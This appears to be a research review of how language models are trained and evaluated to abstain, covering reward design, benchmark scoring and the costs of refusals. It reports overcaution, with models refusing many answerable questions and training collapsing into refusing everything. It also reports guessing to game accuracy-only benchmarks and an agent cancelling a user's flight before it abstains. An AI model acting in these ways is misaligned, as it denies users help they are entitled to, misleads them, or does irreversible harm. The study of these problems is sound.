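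Larger models show the same problem. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 hallucinated at similar rates when they attempted an answer (7.7% and 8.2% of those replies), but GPT-5 mini had declined half the questions and GPT-5 only a tenth. Declining often doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate, either. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions and still hallucinated in half of its remaining replies.

### Paying a model to abstain

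Refusal-aware instruction tuning moves a model's threshold for refusing and may or may not improve the signal that separates known from unknown questions. Newer methods use reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions are above average, so the model learns to abstain on such questions. If most of the group is correct, an abstention is below average and becomes less likely.

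They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When the model had search results to read, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without search results, averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers barely changed, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Random refusals that left the same share of questions answered would have cut correct answers to about 19%, so the training did more than make the model refuse more often.

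Wei and colleagues credit the improvement to the model recognising the limits of its knowledge. As part of their evidence, they report that the trained model abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method got right. This is weak support, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. Their test on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems unlike the training data, is more useful. The untrained model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it declined 91.3% of them. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so learning to abstain on factual questions had not made it refuse maths.

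Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that a fixed reward for abstaining suits neither easy nor hard questions. They tried abstention rewards between 0, the reward for a wrong answer, and 1, the reward for a right one. Qwen3-8B could solve most of the maths problems they used, so an abstention usually scored below the average for its group of sampled answers, and the model hardly ever learned to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B got most of the same problems wrong. With a reward of 0.5 or more, abstaining became its easiest way to score, and it ended up abstaining on everything.

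UCPO separates the two lessons. It compares right answers only with wrong ones, and gives each abstention a fraction γ of the credit that a right answer gets:

γ = *P*<sub>w</sub> ÷ (*P*<sub>u</sub> + *P*<sub>w</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>u</sub>) − *P*<sub>r</sub> ÷ (*P*<sub>r</sub> + *P*<sub>w</sub>) × *P*<sub>u</sub>

Here *P*<sub>r</sub>, *P*<sub>w</sub> and *P*<sub>u</sub> are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group. Suppose two of eight responses are abstentions. If two of the other six are right and four are wrong, γ is 0.42, a strong push towards abstaining. If five are right and one is wrong, γ is only 0.04.

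With UCPO, the share of Llama's attempted maths answers that were right rose from 19.1% to 28.5%. This share is one minus risk, and it could rise simply because the model refused more questions. F1, which also penalises refusals, rose less, from 19.1% to 22.7%. On two multiple-choice exams, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 43.9% to 58.6%, while F1 fell slightly, from 43.9% to 43.1%.

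### Better refusals or better answers?

A trained model can lower its risk at a given coverage by withholding more of its wrong answers or by answering more questions correctly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, a paper from October 2026, separates these two effects.

The researchers add a confidence threshold to an untrained model and set it so that the model answers as many questions as the trained model does. They then compare the two models' risks. They call this matched coverage. It is necessary because varying the threshold produces a curve of risk against coverage, while the trained model gives only one point.

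They then trace what happened to each of the *N* questions. The untrained model got *r*<sub>0</sub>*N* of them wrong. Training may correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, and abstention removes some of the wrong ones. Subtracting both effects from the original errors and dividing by the number of questions still answered, *cN*, gives

*r*(*c*) = *r*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *c* − *G*<sub>ans</sub> − *G*<sub>dis</sub> × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

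The answering ability, *G*<sub>ans</sub>, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by *cN*. The distinguishing ability, *G*<sub>dis</sub>, is the share of declined questions that the untrained model would have got wrong.

In the example of 100 questions, *r*<sub>0</sub> is 0.40 and *c* is 0.64. Withholding 30 wrong and 6 right answers gives a *G*<sub>dis</sub> of 30 ÷ 36, or 0.83. The answers themselves don't change, so *G*<sub>ans</sub> is zero. The risk is then 0.625 − 0.83 × 0.5625, or 15.6% as before. If training had also corrected five of the 10 remaining wrong answers and made one right answer wrong, six errors would remain and the risk would be 9.4%, with no improvement in the refusals.

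The team applied this to TruthRL with Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of factual questions answered from memory: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For the threshold on the untrained model, they tried several confidence measures. The simplest is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Another comes from asking the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy, the strongest measure in this comparison, involves sampling ten more answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

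| Method | Declined questions the untrained model got wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| Threshold on word probability | 59.47 |
| Threshold on the model's own verdict | 74.84 |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.64 |
| TruthRL | 84.29 |

These figures are averages over the nine pairs of model and dataset. When a model is often wrong, even random refusals will often replace wrong answers, so the figures need a baseline. The published risks and coverages imply that, on average, about 55% of random refusals would have replaced wrong answers. Word probability was therefore little better than chance, while semantic entropy and TruthRL were far better. This is also the clearest evidence against an inherent trade-off, since a better confidence measure improved the refusals without changing the model or the number of questions it declined.

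TruthRL learned when to abstain, but no better than a semantic-entropy threshold applied to the untrained model. Its remaining advantage came from its answers, with a *G*<sub>ans</sub> that averaged 5.07 points and was positive in all nine cases. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, at a coverage of 72.7%, the measures used for unknown concepts give a generalisation of 59% for TruthRL and 60% for the threshold, and a specificity of 94% for both. TruthRL's risk was 16.2%, however, compared with 22.1% for the threshold. Nearly all of that gap comes from questions that TruthRL's training had taught the model to answer correctly.

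### Train for accuracy, refuse afterwards

If the advantage lies in the answers, a developer could train a model only to answer well, then use a threshold to decide when it refuses. The researchers call this TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They train the model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. Their best version applies the threshold to the output of a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct.

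The table shows the average risk, in percent, over the same nine pairs. In each row, every method answers as many questions as the trained model named at the left, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trained to abstain | Its risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, abstention worth 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
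| TruthRL, abstention worth 0 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, abstention worth −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than an untrained model with a threshold. Their risk was lower than that of an untrained model that answers everything, so a comparison with only that model would have made them look like an improvement. The test is somewhat unfair to UCPO, because Zeng and colleagues developed it on maths and multiple-choice exams, not on recall of obscure facts.

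The difference between TAPS and TruthRL is smaller. With the probe, TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, on which TAPS led by 5.05 points. On the other two models, TruthRL led by 0.30 points. These results are a good reason to use TAPS as a baseline, but not to conclude that training a model to abstain is pointless.

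Accuracy training lowered the risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the untrained model using the same kind of threshold. But it can also damage the signal the threshold depends on. In Llama, the measures taken from the model's own output often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it to the trained model. Fitting the probe requires answers labelled right or wrong, while semantic entropy needs no labels but requires ten extra answers to every question.

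The researchers also added a probe to TruthRL to withhold some of the answers it would otherwise give. On Natural Questions and PopQA, TruthRL with the probe sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage, and only TAPS could go above it, because when TruthRL abstains, it produces no answer that a looser threshold could let through.

All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions have short answers that are easy to check. The researchers left out malformed replies, which came mostly from the untrained models, and they list larger models, questions with retrieved documents and multi-step tasks as future work. Retrieved documents could matter a good deal, since Wei and colleagues got their highest scores with them. The three datasets also weren't built around neighbouring concepts, so a threshold that works across general trivia might fail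 to separate a village the model knows from a nearby one it doesn't.

### Models that settle on one answer rate

An operator can reset a threshold in seconds, but changing how often a trained model abstains requires retraining it with a different reward, and even that may not work. In eight of the nine pairs above, TruthRL's three rewards for abstaining produced coverages within five points of one another. Lowering the reward for abstaining did not always make a model answer more.

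A finer test with Qwen2.5 varied the value of an abstention. When an abstention was worth −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered almost everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, and raising the value further, up to 0, made little difference.

GRPO's arithmetic is a likely explanation. The method subtracts the group's average from each reward and then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four abstentions and one wrong answer worth −1. After the division, each abstention gets 0.5 and the wrong answer gets −2, whether an abstention was originally worth −0.9 or 0.5. The push toward abstaining disappears only if an abstention is worth exactly −1, the same as a wrong answer. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. He, He and colleagues (2026) published a general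 form of this calculation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and found that groups with all three were rare in their training and became rarer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe a more drastic failure, in which a model drifts towards refusing everything. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and a refusal scores zero. Answering is then better than refusing only when the model is at least 82% likely to be right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages −1.2 points per question if it answers everything. As it stops answering, its average reward climbs towards zero, and the training curve looks like steady improvement.

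The model should then learn to answer the questions it is sure of, but the reward for right answers and the training term that pulls the model towards its original behaviour, which could both bring it back to answering, lose their effect together. The strength of each effect is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering. When *p* falls from one half to 1%, both shrink to about a twenty-fifth of their former strength. In one test, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

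The proof has strict conditions, and Che and colleagues say that part of it doesn't apply to ordinary transformers. TruthRL's models didn't collapse totally either. Before training, Qwen2.5 would have got about two thirds of Natural Questions wrong, so answering every question lost points on average, yet after training it still answered half of them. The standard-deviation argument seems to explain a narrow range better, and collapse seems to be a danger when penalties are high. Che and colleagues propose a remedy similar to TAPS. They train the model to give an answer and a confidence every time, and apply the threshold only when the model is used.

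The range isn't always narrow. In Wei and colleagues' own experiments on CRAG with search results, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions when an abstention was worth −0.5, 0 and 0.5, respectively. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that the higher the penalty used in training on logic puzzles, the fewer errors the model made. Both results show that training can move a model's threshold, but each setting required a separate training run.

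### A confidence target in the prompt

Stating the stakes in the prompt may not be enough to make a model abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that leading models of the time rarely abstained on GSM8K maths problems, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer. With that penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model to follow such prompts. Each training question came with a random target *p*, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a wrong one. If the model's probability of being right is *q*, answering earns (*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) on average, so it should answer only when *q* is above *p*. The model did not learn to do this, and its rates of refusal and hallucination stayed much the same whatever the target.

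The paper by He and colleagues, dated 26 October 2026, is the closest thing to a reply from researchers who train models to abstain. They blame the failure on the division by the standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between targets, so they drop it. Without it, the 9-point penalty at a target of 0.9 would make such questions outweigh the rest. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − *p*)<sup>*b*</sup> and raise *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a wrong answer at a target of 0.9 loses 0.9 points and a correct one earns 0.1. The best policy stays the same because the ratio of penalty to reward does not change.

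Across eight benchmarks, raising the target accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on from 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the highest target of 90%. One set of parameters can therefore cover a wide range of answer rates, which removes a main practical objection to training models to abstain.

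Those averages imply that the stricter target removed roughly a quarter of the model's correct answers and a little over 60% of its wrong ones. That is far better than random refusal, but it is still a move along one trade-off curve between coverage and accuracy. He and colleagues report that their model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, is about as good as that of a model trained to state its confidence, and that a 30-billion-parameter version had the better overall score. To tell whether such training beats TAPS, researchers would need to test both methods on the same model, with the same questions and at the same coverage.

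## How much abstention is right

An operator who can adjust how willing a system is to answer still has to choose a level. The right level depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often each kind of question comes up, which generalisation and specificity don't measure.

### The confidence at which answering pays

When a model is trained with a confidence target, the penalty for wrong answers can be calculated from the target. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). An operator who wants answers only above some confidence *t* should set the penalty at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). This is 1 for *t* = 0.5, as in TruthRL's reward, 3 for *t* = 0.75 (the 2025 paper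 by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives 2), and 9 for *t* = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2.

The same rule works without penalties if a wrong answer earns nothing and an abstention earns *t* points. Some people may find this version easier to use because they only have to decide what fraction of a right answer's points an abstention should earn.

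Both versions assume that a refusal leaves the user no worse off, but it can waste their time or send them to a worse source. If a refusal loses *d* points, answering is better when *p* is greater than (*L* − *d*) ÷ (1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, the threshold falls from 75% when *d* = 0 to 62.5% when *d* = 0.5, so an operator who forgets about *d* will make the system too cautious.

### Tests that reward guessing

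Grading with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, could give a little. They argue that developers also use such scores to choose training data and finished models.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

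They also tested whether scoring models by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple fix. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives percentages of all SimpleQA questions. Each figure for wrong answers is the difference between two published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
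|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 right ones. Accuracy fell, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject the check. But it raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7 ÷ 30, or 0.23, of the credit for a right one. That penalty corresponds to answering only when the answer is at least 19% likely to be right, and hardly anyone would want a factual answer less likely to be right than that.

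Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved all four models' scores. It also improved them when graders applied the same penalty without telling the model, so the check's benefit depends on the penalty, whether or not the model is told about it. The check also appeared to help under the open rubric with no penalty, but in that case the researchers had replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of two answers.

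Stating the stakes tests whether a model can adjust to them. The four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that declined every question would have scored.

Kalai and colleagues disagree with people who expect the problem to disappear as search and larger models push accuracy towards 100%. They argue that some questions will always lack an answer the model can find, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, and that models would still score better by guessing on them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree, and point out that several national exams deduct marks for wrong answers. They propose stating the marking rule in the question and changing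 the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They think extra hallucination tests would have too little influence compared with the many benchmarks that reward accuracy.

A more serious objection, which they raise themselves, is that users rarely state a threshold, so a model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess in ordinary conversation.

The argument proves that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but not that optimising for such scores is the main reason models guess. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, changing only the facts in the training answers cut refusals from 214 to 4 out of 500, with no benchmark score involved. Developers can also resist the incentive, as GPT-5-mini shows. Changing the scoring is probably worthwhile, but it may fix less of the problem than Kalai and colleagues hope.

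### When forbidden questions are rare

With an assigned concept, the uncertainty is about whether the question falls under the ban. Let *q* be the probability that it does, *M* the cost of answering a forbidden question and *N* the cost of refusing a permitted one. Refusing is better when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*N*, or

*q* > *N* ÷ (*M* + *N*)

If answering a forbidden question is nine times as bad as refusing a permitted one, the system should refuse whenever the chance that the question is forbidden exceeds 10%. That chance depends partly on how common forbidden questions are.

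In SELECT, steering made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 69.0% of questions about specific examples of a banned concept (generalisation) and answer 79.2% of questions about related concepts (specificity). If an operator used it to ban rivers, 1,000 incoming questions might include 20 about particular rivers and 980 about near neighbours such as oceans and lakes. At those rates, the model would wrongly answer about 6 of the river questions and wrongly refuse about 204 of the others, so only about 14 of its 218 refusals would be correct.

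Without a ban, the model would have answered all 20 forbidden questions and refused none of the others. Steering prevents 14 forbidden answers but causes 204 needless refusals, so it is worth using only if a forbidden answer is at least 15 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the 1,000 questions were split evenly between forbidden and other questions, steering would prevent 345 forbidden answers and cause 104 needless refusals, and would be worth using even if a forbidden answer were only a third as bad as a needless refusal.

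How often forbidden questions come up can also matter when choosing between techniques with similar *J* scores. Averaged over SELECT's four open models, steering and supervised fine-tuning differ by only 1.5 points on *J*. On the same 20 forbidden and 980 allowed questions, steering would wrongly answer 8 and wrongly refuse 133, while fine-tuning would wrongly answer 4 and wrongly refuse 302. Fine-tuning therefore adds about 45 needless refusals for each additional forbidden answer it prevents. A bank that could be sued over one forbidden answer might accept that trade-off, but a school probably shouldn't.

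These totals are too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because SELECT measures specificity on close neighbours and most real questions are about something else. If only 80 of the 980 permitted questions concerned near neighbours, and the model refused 1% of the other 900 (a made-up rate), it would make about 26 needless refusals instead of 204. A geography site would get more near neighbours than a bank would, so operators need to check their own logs before choosing a technique.

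### Where models stand

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still refuse many questions it should answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a HalluLens result in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers on one factual task, but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on questions with supporting documents. It started with questions that leading models answered correctly, then used 176 recipes to introduce defects, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, at three levels of severity. The model should answer despite the defect at the lowest level and refuse at the other two. The mildly altered questions serve much the same purpose as siblings in SELECT, since they resemble the questions the model should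 refuse.

No leading model scored above 80% on both answering and refusing. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal score, 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 47.4%. GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but also more than 60% of those it should have answered. In the terms used for concepts, its generalisation was about 96% and its specificity was below 40%.

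The refusal scores understate how well the models abstain, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. GPT-4o almost always refused when it should have, but gave the right reason only about 54% of the time. The test concerns defects in documents, so it is indirect evidence about concepts missing from a model's memory. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

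A more recent result suggests the opposite fault, too little abstention. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 57% accuracy on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience knowledge test, the highest at that time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. The site's description implies that this rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only about 6%. This is a second-hand report, but it fits the pattern in the SimpleQA results, where knowing more did not make models much more likely to abstain.

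### How people react to "I am unable to answer"

Nahar and colleagues studied how people respond to refusals in an online experiment with 599 adults in the United States. Each participant read 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law and rated prepared replies, which were displayed as if a model were typing them. The replies were correct answers, deliberately false answers, or refusals worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or very similarly. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. In one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups, the refusals also gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

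Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals even though they rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals, but the rise to 1.41 among people who saw four was not statistically significant.

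Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could teach a model to guess, because raters would prefer a doubtful answer to none. This would add to the incentive to guess that benchmark scores already create. They didn't test this by training a model, and preference training doesn't always have this effect. OLMo 3, for example, refused far more biography requests after preference training than before.

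Participants also did not rate the answers of a refusing system as more accurate than those of a system that always answered. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically see caution as discernment. But the refusals in this experiment were no more discerning than random ones. The group with no refusals saw nine correct and nine false answers, and the groups with four refusals saw seven of each. Since half of the answers were false in every group, participants were right not to trust the refusing system more. It is still unclear how people would respond to a system whose refusals replaced mostly false answers, which is what a developer who has improved *J* needs to know.

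The participants also had nothing at stake, since they hadn't chosen the questions and didn't have to act on the answers. Someone who had missed a train because a model made up the timetable might rate a refusal more favorably.

### Partial answers

Kalai and colleagues point out that, besides giving a less exact answer, a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask the user a question. They suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence exceeds the threshold. The threshold then applies to what the response claims, so a model can keep the parts it is sure of.

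The option of a partial answer raises the confidence needed for a full one, as in Ellinger and Groh's scores for dates. If the model is certain of a partial answer worth *v* points, a full answer is better only if *p* is greater than (*v* + *L*) ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty *L* of 3 and a partial answer worth 0.4, the threshold rises from 75% to 85%. For an assigned concept, a partial answer may be worth nothing, since a partial answer about the Nile can still break the ban.

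When a measure sorts every reply into answers and refusals, the scores depend on how the tester counts partial answers. For example, on 100 questions about unknown villages, a model might decline 60, partly answer 30 and fully answer 10. On 100 questions about known villages, it might decline 10, partly answer 20 and fully answer 70. If the tester counts partial answers as refusals, generalisation is 90%, specificity is 70% and *J* is 60 points. If the tester counts them as answers, the figures are 60%, 90% and 50 points. A developer could therefore appear to have traded specificity for generalisation by changing only the counting rule.

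A third category for partial answers avoids this problem, but the tester then has to check those answers for false claims, since PhantomBench showed that even a reply that abstains can contain them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can do harm before it abstains. In an example from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat and then tells the user it can't complete the booking. A test that scored only the final message might count this as a correct abstention, although the user now has no flight.

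The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools. When a task involves changing something, the agent passes the version it should abstain on only if the critical action is absent from the log and a judging model classifies its final message as an abstention.

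Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero, and one that acts at random could score at most 25%. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks. The scores don't measure how often agents do irreversible damage, because about half of the pairs ask only for information. Each model attempted each task only once.

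An agent should require much more confidence before taking an irreversible action than before giving most answers. If a mistaken cancellation is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, the agent should be more than 95% sure before it cancels. It can often become that sure with a quick lookup of the available seats. An agent that cancels before it is that sure has failed, even if it judges the case perfectly one step later.

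### Which error is worse?

One argument for treating a missed refusal as the worse error is that users are less likely to notice it. A user who gets a refusal knows they still need an answer and can look elsewhere, but one who gets a convincing falsehood has no reason to. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI-generated persona invented answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases. A false answer can also harm people who never used the system, such as a patient whose nurse asked it about a dose. In its published ranking, OpenAI puts a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers.

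A wrong answer and a forbidden answer aren't equally serious. If a model told to avoid rivers correctly describes the Nile, nobody is misinformed, and the harm depends on why the operator banned the topic. The case for caution is strong when a ban has a serious purpose or when someone will act on a fact the model doesn't know.

Those who worry more about needless refusals can point to their number. A single one does little harm, but in the river ban example there were 204 for every 6 missed refusals. They are also harder to notice, because a student who gets no help with an essay about oceans usually just closes the window, whereas a false answer can lead to a complaint or a news story.

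The user study suggests that customer surveys would also miss needless refusals. Participants rated individual refusals close to the lowest possible score, yet their overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups that saw zero, two or four refusals. An operator who relied on overall ratings could conclude that users do not mind refusals. To estimate how many refusals are needless, the operator would have to sample refused questions from the logs and check which ones the model could and should have answered.
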